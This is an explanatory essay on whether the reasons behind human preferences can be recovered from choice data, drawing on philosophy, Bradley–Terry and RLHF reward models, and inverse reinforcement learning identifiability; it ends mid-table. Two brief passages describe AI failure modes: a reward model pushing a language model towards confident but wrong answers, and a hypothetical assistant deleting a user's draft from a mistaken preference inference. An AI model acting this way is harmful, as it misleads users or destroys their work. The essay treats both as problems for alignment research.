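# Can the stated reasons behind human preferences be recovered from choice data alone?

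## Choices, reasons and what it would mean to recover them

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have long inferred what people care about from their choices, usually starting with only a record of which option was chosen. Whether such a record is enough to recover people's reasons has become a practical question in artificial intelligence, because developers train AI systems on large collections of human choices that come without explanations.

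*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) introduces the problem with a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. She may have wanted small classes or a liberal arts curriculum. She may have a cousin in Providence, or a father who went to Brown and hoped she would too. Brown also comes before Penn State in the alphabet. People who hear the story dismiss that explanation without noticing, but her choice alone doesn't rule it out.

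Choice data records which option a person picked from those on offer, without any explanation. A stated reason is what the person says made them choose as they did. An operative reason is a consideration that made a difference to the choice, whether or not the person names it. An inferred criterion is a rule, weight or written principle that an analyst or algorithm derives from choice data. The student's stated reason might be the small classes, while the operative one was her father. The inferred criterion might be "prefers private universities", which she may never have thought about. A stated reason lies behind a choice only if it was also operative, so recovering the stated reasons behind a preference means finding out both what the person says and whether it made a difference to the choice.

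### Having a reason and acting because of it

Donald Davidson's 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" is a classic philosophical treatment of the gap between a reason someone has and the reason they acted on. Davidson held that a reason for acting consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants light and believes the switch will give it. He also alerts a prowler outside, but he didn't want to do that or know he was doing it, so his desire for light and his belief about the switch are not a reason for alerting the prowler.

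Such a pair shows what the agent saw in favor of an action, but not yet why the agent acted. In the lecture notes *Davidson’s “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”*, Speaks (2004) quotes Davidson's central point that someone may have a reason for doing a thing, and do it, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it". The student may want small classes and know that Brown has them. She may also want to please her father and know that choosing Brown would do so. Either reason makes sense of her choice, but if she chose Brown only to please her father, she had class size as a reason and did not act on it.

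Davidson proposed that the word "because" marks a cause, so the reason the student acted on is the one that brought about her choice. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he argued that we can have many reasons for doing something but act on only one of them, and that only causation explains the difference. Many of his contemporaries thought that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will* credits Davidson with demolishing that consensus and making the causal view dominant. The causal view also suggests a test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* applies to Othello, who would not have killed Desdemona had he not believed her unfaithful. For the student, the test is whether she would still have picked Brown if her father had gone somewhere else.

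Davidson himself raised a difficulty for the causal view. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His want and his belief caused the movement, yet he did not let go for that reason, or for any reason. Davidson answered that a reason must cause the action "in the right way", but as Speaks notes, that way is hard to specify. The philosopher Sandis gives a more ordinary example, in which the smell of baking may move someone to enter a shop and buy a loaf without being that person's own reason for buying it.

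Philosophers who care about this difference often use "operative reason" narrowly, for what the agent took to favour the act, and the Stanford Encyclopedia lists the term in that sense. The wider sense, which includes the smell of the bread, suits a question about data better, because a statistician who studies sales will find that smell and price both affect them. The wider sense is also stricter in one respect than "motivating reason" in Dietrich and List (2013), *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, which covers anything that *may* affect a preference. An operative reason must actually make a difference to the preference, a more demanding alternative that the paper mentions.

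Davidson also allowed that people can be wrong about their own reasons. Someone who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and may be mistaken about which motive led them to do it. Davidson thought outside evidence rarely shows people to be wrong about this. How rare such mistakes are is one of the main disagreements among later researchers.

### Turning choices into scores

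Much of the statistical work on choice data starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. The model gives each option a score, *r*, and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person picks one option over the other:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The expression on the right is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. If Brown scores 3 for the student and Penn State scores 2, the difference is 1, and the probability that she picks Brown is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Lambert (2025) stresses in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference matters, so scores of 103 and 102 would also give 0.73. An analyst normally uses the formula in reverse, starting with known choices and fitting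 the scores that make those choices most probable.

A score alone does not give a reason for a choice. To get closer to one, analysts build the score from properties of the options and give each property an attribute weight, which is how much a difference in that property moves the choice. Suppose Brown leads Penn State by one unit on small classes and by one unit on earliness in the alphabet. The probability of choosing Brown is 0.73 whether the weights are 1 on classes and 0 on the alphabet or the reverse. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that the standard model treats all such differences as equally plausible contributors, and there can be thousands of them. The text encoder in their experiments converts each option's description into 4,096 numbers.

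### Why developers of AI need an answer

The same formula helps shape how chatbots respond. In Lambert's account, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three basic steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. They use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a single score. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

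Training adjusts the reward model's scores to reduce a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the person picked. The penalty is about 0.31 if the model scored that answer one point above the other, and about 1.31 if one point below. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, a standard statistical method applied here on a very large scale. At this stage of training, developers now combine RLHF with training on model answers and with reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a computer can check. According to Lambert, RLHF still dominates the part that deals with human preferences.

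The person who compares the answers in this recipe never has to explain a choice. This matters because people may not choose for the reasons the developers had in mind. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Suppose two labellers mark the same answer as better, one because it is correct and the other because it sounds confident. Their rows in the dataset will be identical. A reward model that relies on tone will fit both rows, and the last step will then push the language model towards sounding confident, even when it has the facts wrong. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, add that data of this kind are hard to audit, and that the problem is worst when developers treat them as a proxy for human values.

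### Four standards of success

A researcher who reports having recovered someone's criteria from choice data could mean any of four things. From the weakest to the strongest:

1. The inferred criterion predicts similar choices. The usual check is on held-out choices, which the analyst kept back from fitting.
2. It matches the words people use, so that the chooser's stated reason and the inferred criterion agree.
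3. It names what caused the choice, which is the operative reason.
4. It decides unfamiliar cases correctly, giving the verdict that the chooser's operative reasons would give in situations unlike those in the data.

Prediction is the easiest of these to check, and *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends testing a reward model by its held-out accuracy, among other measures, rather than interpreting its raw scores. But a criterion can predict choices well even if the chooser would find it baffling. Suppose the student also prefers Amherst to Ohio State and Carleton to Rutgers. "Take whichever comes first in the alphabet" fits all three choices, and it will keep predicting her choices as long as the small colleges on offer come first. Clifford and colleagues describe a similar problem in systems where a language model reads a set of preferences and writes a constitution, a short list of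 principles meant to reproduce them. Different ways of producing the list can yield constitutions that reproduce the choices equally well but differ substantially in content. If two such lists conflict about what mattered, they cannot both match the reasons the choosers would give.

An inferred criterion can also match the chooser's stated reason but miss the cause of the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will help reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but the real motive may be that some members of the government have money in a firm selling low-sugar drinks. If ministers mention only obesity in public, an analyst who infers from their votes that they favour measures against child obesity has matched the stated reason and missed the real one. Dietrich and List use the term "ex post rationalization" for pretending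 to have acted for a respectable reason. The reverse can happen too. Comparing sales records with baking times might show that the bread smell influences customers, though none would mention it. Because an analysis can find the cause without matching any stated reason, the ranking of these two standards is only rough.

Knowing the cause of one choice may not be enough to predict the next. Suppose class size did tip the student towards Brown, and she now gets an offer from a college with even smaller classes at twice the price. To predict her choice, we would also need to know how much weight she gives to money. In the simplest case that Dietrich and List consider, each reason has a fixed weight and the person adds up the weights, so anyone who knows them can work out every new choice. But their theory also covers people for whom the force of a reason depends on which other reasons are present.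 Small classes might attract the student to a philosophy department but put her off a conservatoire, where she wants a full orchestra. Clifford and colleagues faced a practical form of this difficulty, because a list of principles does not specify what to do when the principles conflict. They compared two ways of applying the same principles, a language model that read the whole list and a simple majority vote among the principles. The two methods agreed on only 73% of comparisons.

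Developers should worry most about models that predict well on familiar cases but make wrong decisions on new ones. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) tests for this failure in simulated robot tasks. During training, the background colour of the scene is always paired with the preferred behaviour, and in the test the researchers reverse the pairing. A reward model that had learned to score the colour would predict choices like those in training perfectly but prefer the wrong behaviour in the test. The alphabet rule fails in the same way when the student has to choose between Williams and Arizona State.

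### The main positions

An example adapted slightly from Dietrich and List shows why the problem is hard but may not be hopeless. One voter cares only that health care is available to everyone, and another cares only that it is cheap for her. If they choose between a plan with both features and a plan with neither, they both pick the first, so the choice doesn't help tell their reasons apart. If they choose between a universal but expensive plan and a cheap but restricted one, they pick different plans.

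Researchers disagree about how much an analyst can learn from a well-chosen second question. The most pessimistic view is that many sets of criteria will always fit the same choices, especially if people sometimes choose badly by their own standards. Others hold that an analyst can identify a single set by combining sound assumptions about the chooser with choices designed to distinguish between the candidate reasons. Some psychologists doubt that there is always a finished preference to recover, since people may form one while looking for reasons. A related view, which *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) applies to RLHF, is that people often make up their stated reasons after the fact. Some researchers conclude that the only way to learn people's reasons is to ask for them. Wojtowicz and colleagues take a step in that direction with a system that shows people the reasons it inferred for their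 choices and lets them correct those inferences.

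## The case against: many criteria fit the same choices

The pessimistic view applies even to people who choose consistently. A woman looking for a flat might care about size and light and weigh them the same way every time, with her choices varying slightly only because of the random noise that the Bradley–Terry model allows for. An analyst who knew that she chose this consistently and watched her for years could still fail to find out whether she cared about size, light or both.

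### Flats that differ in two ways at once

Suppose each flat has a score for size and a score for light, and that in every pair she sees the two differences are equal. If one flat is a unit larger, it is also a unit brighter. Write *d* for the difference and *w* for the attribute weights. The lead of flat A over flat B is then

$$r_A - r_B = w_{\text{size}}\,d + w_{\text{light}}\,d = (w_{\text{size}} + w_{\text{light}})\,d$$

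Only the sum of the weights affects the lead. With weights of (1, 0), she cares only about size. With (0, 1), she cares only about light. With (2, −1), she dislikes light but wants space enough to put up with it. All three pairs of weights add up to 1, so all three give the larger flat a probability of 0.73 when *d* is 1 and 0.88 when *d* is 2. Any record of her choices is therefore equally probable under all three. More data of this kind will make the analyst surer that the weights add up to 1, but will never show what each weight is. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that the Bradley–Terry model identifies differences in reward only for the kinds of comparison that the data cover.

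Different sets of weights fit the same choices whenever some change to the weights cancels out in every observed pair. This is hard to avoid when options have many properties. If a score is a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers that describe each option in Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiments, fewer than 4,096 comparisons will leave at least one such change possible. Analysts often use an extra rule to choose among the weights that fit. A common rule is to pick the smallest weights, which would give (0.5, 0.5) for the flats, though her choices support that answer no better than the other three.

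Adding one large, dark flat to the list would have helped, and some researchers have shown how much ambiguity well-chosen options can remove. But a good deal can remain even when the analyst knows what someone would do in every situation that could arise. The clearest results on this come from inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour.

### Rewards behind a whole pattern of behaviour

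*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the example of a psychologist who wants to know what motivates a mouse in a maze. The mouse's environment, the maze, consists of states (the squares), actions (the moves) and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. It also has a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step the mouse has to wait. A policy specifies the mouse's action in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total of discounted rewards. A psychologist who knows the policy knows far more than a normal record of choices contains, because the policy also covers squares the mouse has never visited.

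Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. At every state, following the policy must give at least as much expected total reward as taking some other action first and then returning to the policy. These conditions are linear inequalities, and the region of reward functions that satisfy them always includes the constant ones. If every square gives the mouse the same reward, every route earns the same total, so anything the mouse does is optimal, including sitting still.

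Ng and Russell called the existence of so many solutions "degeneracy". They suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by the widest margin. This rules out constant rewards, but only because the analyst assumes that the mouse wants something in particular.

A constant reward is not a plausible account of what a mouse wants, so it matters how much of the ambiguity is this trivial. Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity into two kinds. One is representational ambiguity, which covers constant rewards and choices of unit. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states create the same incentives as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, just as a price is the same in dollars and in cents. No experiment can remove this ambiguity, and Amin and Singh argue that there is little reason to try.

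Experimental ambiguity arises when the observed behaviour is optimal under two reward functions that express different incentives. In one of Amin and Singh's mazes, the mouse always takes a shortest path to a square *x*. It may be attracted only to *x*, or it may also be attracted, less strongly, to another square, *y*, and pass through *y* whenever a shortest path to *x* allows. Both explanations predict the same moves from every square, so the mouse's choices in this maze can't show whether it cares about *y* at all, which matters for understanding its reasons. Watching it in a maze with different walls could settle the question.

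### Potential shaping

A reward function can also change a great deal, in ways that seem to reverse what the chooser likes, without changing the best behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described the best-known way of doing this. Potential shaping gives each state *s* an arbitrary number Φ(*s*), its potential, and builds a new reward function *R′* from the old one:

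$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here *a* is the action, *s′* is the state it leads to, and γ is the discount factor. Each move gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. States where the process ends have a potential of 0.

A woman can walk home from work directly or through a park. She gets a reward of 2 for going straight home, 4 for going to the park, and 0 for walking home from the park. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the potentials of the three states are 3 for work, −10 for the park and 0 for home.

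| Move | Original reward | Calculation | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work to home | 2 | 2 + 0.9 × 0 − 3 | −1 |
| Work to park | 4 | 4 + 0.9 × (−10) − 3 | −8 |
| Park to home | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − (−10) | 10 |

Under the original rewards, going straight home earns 2 and going through the park earns 4 + 0.9 × 0 = 4. Under the new rewards, going straight home earns −1 and going through the park earns −8 + 0.9 × 10 = 1. Both totals fall by 3, the potential of the place where she starts, so the park route is still ahead by 2.

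The park's potential cancels out of the sum. She gains 0.9 × (−10) when she enters the park and loses −10 when she leaves, but the loss comes one step later, so it is also discounted to 0.9 × (−10). The same cancellation happens at every intermediate state on a route of any length. Only the starting state's potential remains, and it is the same for every route from there, so it can't affect which route is best.

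The two columns of rewards describe the person very differently, though. In the original, she goes through the park because she enjoys it, while in the new version she hates going to the park and does it for the pleasure of coming home. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, see this as the basic difficulty of the field, because behaviour reflects immediate and future rewards together and the analyst has to separate them.

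Cao and colleagues also count how much a person's choices leave undetermined. Suppose she chooses among 4 actions in each of 100 states, with some randomness, and the reward depends on the state and the action. The reward function then consists of 400 numbers. Her probabilities of choosing the four actions in a given state add up to 1, so her behaviour supplies only three independent numbers per state, or 300 in all. That leaves 100 unknowns, one for each state, which the analyst can set to any values and still find a reward function that fits. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that behaviour leaves open essentially only a potential for each state, for this kind of chooser, when the environment and discount factor are known.

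Economists usually take even less as known. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the unknowns include the chooser's rewards, her discount factor, and her beliefs about what each action will lead to. Without further restrictions, the same choices fit many combinations of the three. A woman who never walks through the park may dislike it, or she may believe that the gates close at five. Davidson's account of a reason requires both an attitude and a belief, and a choice alone doesn't reveal either one.

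### What each kind of data leaves open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) asked how much ambiguity about a reward function would remain with unlimited data, for each of several kinds of data. They proved which changes to the reward function would leave each kind of data unchanged. These changes differ between kinds of data more than one might expect.

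Perfectly optimal behaviour is one of the least informative sources, because it is consistent with any change to the reward function that keeps the same actions best in every state. If the woman always goes through the park, the analyst learns that the park route is worth more to her than going straight home, but not whether the difference is 2 or 2,000. Potential shaping is one of the changes that keep the same actions best, but there are many others, because the actions she never takes can have any value below that of the action she does take.

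Noisily rational behaviour reveals more about a person's criterion than perfectly rational behaviour does. In the standard model, a person usually takes the best action but sometimes takes a worse one, and the worse it is, the less often she takes it. The frequency of her lapses therefore indicates how much worse the other action is by her criterion. If she goes through the park on 88% of days, and the analyst knows how noisy she is, the Bradley–Terry curve puts the park about 2 points ahead of the alternative. Skalse and colleagues proved that, under both of the usual ways of modelling the noise, only two kinds of change to the criterion would leave such behaviour the same.

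One of them is potential shaping. The other applies if rewards can depend on the chance outcome of an action. Suppose a band plays in the park on half of all days, and she can't tell in advance which. She might get a reward of 4 from the park whether or not there is a band, or she might get 8 when the band is playing and 0 when it isn't. The average is 4 either way, so she will go to the park equally often, and the analyst can't tell whether she likes the park itself or the band.

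The third kind of data, comparisons between trajectories, is the closest to what chatbot developers collect. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as a complete walk home. What we can learn from these comparisons depends on which pieces the person compares. If she compares complete walks, with the same sort of noise as before, her answers cannot rule out potential shaping that gives every starting state the same potential. The original and reshaped rewards both put the park walk ahead by 2, so she would give the same answers under either. Her answers also don't determine the rewards for moves she could never reach.

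If she also compares fragments of walks, nearly all the ambiguity disappears. If the analyst asked whether she would rather take the single step from work to the park or do nothing, she would choose the step about 98% of the time under the original rewards and almost never under the reshaped ones. Skalse and colleagues proved that noisy comparisons of all possible fragments determine the reward of every possible move. Rating whole chatbot answers is more like comparing complete walks.

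Noise helps here too. If a person compared fragments without error, her choices would reveal which she preferred but not by how much. In some environments, any change to her reward function that kept the order of the rewards and left zeros at zero would fit those choices equally well. Choices between gambles can recover some of the missing information. If she chooses between one walk for certain and a coin flip between two others, her answers show the relative sizes of the differences in value between the walks. They still don't determine the unit of measurement or rule out the shaping that comparisons of complete walks also leave open.

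These results describe the most an ideal analyst could learn. They assume that the chooser follows the model exactly and answers each question often enough to reveal precise probabilities. Skalse and colleagues stress that their findings on comparisons depend very heavily on the exact form of the noise. The ambiguity grows quickly under a looser model. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparison probabilities alone can't separate what people value from what they notice and what they pick by default. Real people also make systematic mistakes, and an analyst who doesn't know the pattern faces a harder problem than any described so far.

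### When the ambiguity is harmless

Having many candidate criteria may not matter if they all lead to the same decisions, as Skalse and colleagues point out. Someone who wants a robot to walk home as the woman does can use either column of the table, because both send it through the park. Skalse and colleagues show that most of the data sources they studied contain enough information to work out an optimal policy, as long as the environment stays the same. Noiseless comparisons are the main exception.

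Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that all reward functions that fit a noisily rational person's behaviour rank every possible policy in the same order, including policies the person would never follow. They call the remaining ambiguity "unproblematic" if the model of the chooser is correct and the environment doesn't change. By contrast, perfectly optimal behaviour shows which policy is best but, except in the simplest environments, not how the others rank, so it would be of limited help to someone who had to pick a second-best option.

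This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the number of candidate criteria alone makes recovery impossible, but it helps less when circumstances change. Suppose the woman becomes less patient and her discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Under the original rewards, the park route still earns 4, against 2 for going straight home. Under the reshaped rewards, the park route earns −8 + 0.5 × 10 = −3, against −1 for going straight home, so she should now go straight home. Or suppose the band cuts back to playing one day in ten. The park route still earns 4 if she likes the park itself, but if she likes the band it earns only 0.8 on average, and she would do better to go straight home.

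Skalse and Abate prove that such cases are typical. They measure how much two reward functions differ in the new environment on a scale from 0 to 1. If the chances that actions lead to particular states change even slightly, some of the reward functions that fitted the old behaviour will be at the maximum distance from each other. Any change in the discount factor has the same effect, unless actions make no difference in the environment. These are worst-case results, and an analyst with sensible assumptions might never pick such extreme candidates, even though the data permit them. The result about chances also depends on letting rewards vary with how an action turns out, as they did with the band.

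When people discount the future unevenly, their preferences are harder to infer from their choices, even if the environment doesn't change. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied choosers who don't shrink rewards by the same factor at each step. Behavioural research suggests that people are more like this and discount hyperbolically, so a reward *t* steps away counts for about 1/(1 + *t*) of its value. In their example, joining a gym costs 1, exercising costs 16 and the benefits are worth 30. Before joining, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3, or 1, so it looks worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2, or −1, so going home is better.

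An adviser might want to know what someone who doesn't discount the future at a steady rate would do if she did. Skalse and Abate show that, in nearly all environments, the adviser can't work this out from her behaviour. For almost any steady discount factor the adviser might choose, two reward functions can predict exactly the same behaviour from her but imply different plans under that factor.

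Whether the leftover ambiguity is harmless therefore depends on what the analyst wants the reward function for. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people adjust their behaviour when a government changes its policies, so a model that only captures their past behaviour can't predict how they will respond. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, accept that the candidate reward functions may imply different behaviour in a new setting, and propose a criterion for deciding which behaviour to choose anyway. That may be the right approach for a robot that has to act, but it doesn't tell the analyst which candidate is true. Skalse and Abate (2024) similarly say that an analyst needs a person's true intentions to understand her, but not just to imitate her.

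### From a unique reward to a reason

Even if all these problems went away and the analyst knew for certain that the woman's reward for going to the park was 4, he would still not know why she valued it. She might like the trees or the quiet, or she might hope to run into a friend. A reward function gives each situation a number for how good it is to her, without specifying which features of the situation make it good.

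The analyst could try to split the 4 into weights for trees, quiet and company, but he would then face the same problem as with the flats. If the only park on her way home is both leafy and quiet, a weight of 4 on the trees fits her choices as well as a weight of 4 on the quiet. He would need to see her choose between parks that have one quality without the other. He would also need to have thought of the friend, since he can't give a weight to a property that is missing from his list.

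A complete list of properties with the correct weights would bring him closer, but people can want the same property for different reasons. Two buyers might both put a weight of 1 on light and 0 on size, one because she paints and the other because dark rooms make her gloomy. They would agree on every flat's score, so they would tend to make the same choices from any list an estate agent could show them. If the painter gave up painting, she might well stop paying extra for light, while the other buyer would carry on. Nobody could predict this difference from their reward functions for flats, because the functions are identical.

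## The case against when people also make mistakes

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) uses a graduate student to illustrate the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. The student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but she loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline. If we assumed that she always acted as she preferred, we would have to conclude that she wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline.

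Allowing for random slips doesn't help much, because an analyst still can't tell whether the writer underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A wrong theory of her mistakes can also do harm. An analyst who thought she gave too much weight to immediate pleasures might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing. Shah and colleagues would not want an AI system to act on that inference by deleting her draft so that she could enjoy rewriting it.

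The results about the walk through the park assumed that the analyst knew how the woman turned her wants into behaviour. Without that knowledge, he has to infer both her reward function and her planner from the same record. The planner is the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into behaviour.

### Any want fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person's behavior as *p*(*R*) = π. The planner *p* maps the reward function *R* to the policy π, which is what the person does in every state. They assume that the analyst knows the whole policy and the environment, so the analyst has nothing more to learn by watching the person.

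Each night a man can set his alarm for six or leave it off, and each morning he can get up or stay in bed. He always sets it and always stays in bed. Most people would say he wants to get up early but gives in when the alarm rings.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the same policy whatever the reward function is. If a man sets his alarm for six and stays in bed, such a planner fits his behaviour whether he longs to be up at six or dreads it. New walls in a maze could show whether a mouse cared about a second square, but observing the man in new situations need not show what he wants, because the planner can also determine what he does in those.

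This would be a problem for an assistant trying to serve him. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the assistant does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function. If the man would lose 10 points from the worst possible mistake, the assistant can't guarantee that he will lose fewer than 5.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, doesn't solve the problem. Scientists usually apply it when many hypotheses fit the data, and it might seem enough to dismiss the theorem, since a planner that ignores wants is an implausible theory of a person.

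### Three explanations of the alarm clock

They start with three pairs of planner and reward function that fit any policy but that nobody would seriously propose. For the man with the alarm clock, the pairs are:

| Pair | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Sets the alarm and stays in bed, whatever the rewards |
| Greedy | 1 for setting the alarm, 1 for staying in bed, 0 for leaving it off or getting up | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
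| Anti-greedy | −1 for setting the alarm, −1 for staying in bed, 0 for leaving it off or getting up | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Three different explanations predict a person's behaviour perfectly. In the first, he wants nothing and acts out of habit. In the second, he wants exactly what he does at each moment and never makes a mistake. In the third, he always does the worst thing he can.

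Armstrong and Mindermann measure how simple such explanations are by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of a thing. Suppose the simplest pair that fits the man's behaviour takes 10,000 bits. Applying its planner to its reward function gives his policy, so a program for the policy need only be slightly longer. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the three pairs. The greedy reward function, for example, is 1 if an action is what he does and 0 otherwise. If these steps add at most 50 bits, each of the three pairs takes at most 10,050, so a preference for short programs does little to exclude them.

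A similar trick produces a more worrying pair of planner and reward function. In the ordinary explanation, the man values getting up but has a weakness for his bed. The new explanation reverses the reward function, so that he dreads getting up, and uses a planner that reverses any reward function it receives before planning as the old one did. The two reversals cancel out, so his behaviour stays the same. He now plans every night to do what he dreads, and every morning his weakness for his bed keeps him there. This explanation is only two minus signs longer than the ordinary one, but an assistant who believed it would hide the clock to let him sleep instead of pulling off the blankets to get him up.

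Some obvious fixes don't work. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't remove the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. It doesn't remove the other two pairs either if the planner can read the reward function's code. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function also fails, because one half of each of these pairs is already trivial.

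### How much of this is proved

The first theorem and the fact that the three pairs fit any policy are beyond dispute. The claim that these pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest pair holds only in a programming language where the conversions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a language "reasonable" and leave it to intuition how short the conversions must be. Someone could design a language that writes the true pair as a single 0 and needs enormous programs for everything else. The conversions do look short in ordinary languages, so the condition is fairly mild, but whether a language meets it is still a matter of judgement.

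"Nearly as simple" also allows for a constant difference in complexity, and the size of that constant matters. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a ten-bit gap favors the simpler explanation by about 1,000 to 1. A referee for NIPS, a machine-learning conference, complained in its published 2018 reviews that an earlier version of the paper set no upper limit on its constant. The referee still expected the central claim to hold, and raised the paper's score after reading the authors' reply.

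The weakest step is the claim that the explanation people would accept is more complex than the three artificial ones. Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture and support it mostly with qualitative arguments. One is that human biases take a lot of information to describe. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to include such details.

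But the policy contains those details too. If people's behaviour really does come from biases acting on wants, the shortest program for that behaviour might describe the biases and the wants, and the ordinary explanation would then be the simplest. The same kind of argument would also undermine physics, where a law of nature that only listed events in order could fit everything.

Armstrong and Mindermann's better argument is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Slovic and Tversky asked people about a famous puzzle involving gambles. The people they asked gave different answers about what was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing the case for one answer. A planner that matches our judgement about the man's weakness therefore includes information about our standards as well as about him, and we can't learn our standards from his behaviour.

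The result about opposite rewards doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the ordinary explanation is the simplest, its mirror image is almost as simple. The mirror image's two minus signs are not a good reason to reject it, because they depend on notation. A programmer who recorded costs instead of rewards would put them in the ordinary explanation.

### Opposite wants in ordinary situations

An example in the paper's appendix shows that opposite goals can fit the same choice without such a strange planner. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and believe, from the odds, that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win big, and believe, from his confidence, that he has the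 better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, and either way she acts sensibly given her beliefs.

Armstrong and Mindermann say that in practice we could watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, but that we would already be making many assumptions about her in doing so. In the example, they can also settle the matter by reading her decision procedure as computer code, provided the names in the code mean what they seem to mean, but nobody can read a human poker player's decision procedure that way.

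Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study people who learn from experience which of several options is best, including people who misperceive how their choices turn out. Suppose a man has two local cafés, where the coffee is good 80% and 40% of the time, but he notices only half of the good cups. To him, the coffee seems good 40% and 20% of the time. Another man notices every good cup, but the coffee at his two cafés really is good only 40% and 20% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that if both men start with the same beliefs and learn in the same way, they are equally likely to make any given sequence of visits. In simulations of this kind of bias, the classifiers they trained on the choices did no better than chance.

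An analyst who could taste the coffee could tell the two men apart, so this result depends on the analyst seeing only their choices. Serving them bad coffee on purpose wouldn't distinguish them, since both would notice it. It would help detect confirmation bias, where someone who expects good coffee explains away the bad cups and keeps coming back. In simulations, deliberate failures exposed choosers with this bias in 16 to 27 rounds, but Biechy and colleagues think even 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real users.

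### One diner, several rationales

Economists have studied a related problem without using planners. If one ranking of the options explains all of a person's choices, then removing options he didn't pick from a menu can't change his choice. A diner described by Luce and Raiffa breaks this rule. He picks steak when the menu offers steak, chicken and frog's legs, but chicken when the frog's legs are removed.

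Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, proved that if such a person can use a different ranking, or rationale, for each menu, at most *N* − 1 rankings are needed to explain his choices among *N* options. The proof starts with any option, *b*, that he doesn't pick from the full menu. For each other option, it uses a ranking that puts that option first and *b* second. If he picks something other than *b*, the ranking with his pick first explains the choice. If he picks *b*, some option must be missing from the menu, and the ranking with that option first and *b* second explains the choice.

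With three dishes, two rankings are always enough. Suppose the diner also prefers both steak and chicken to frog's legs when he has only two dishes to choose from. At least two different pairs of rankings then explain everything he does:

| Menu | His choice | Ranking used in the first explanation | Ranking used in the second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steak, chicken | Chicken | Chicken, steak, frog's legs | Frog's legs, chicken, steak |
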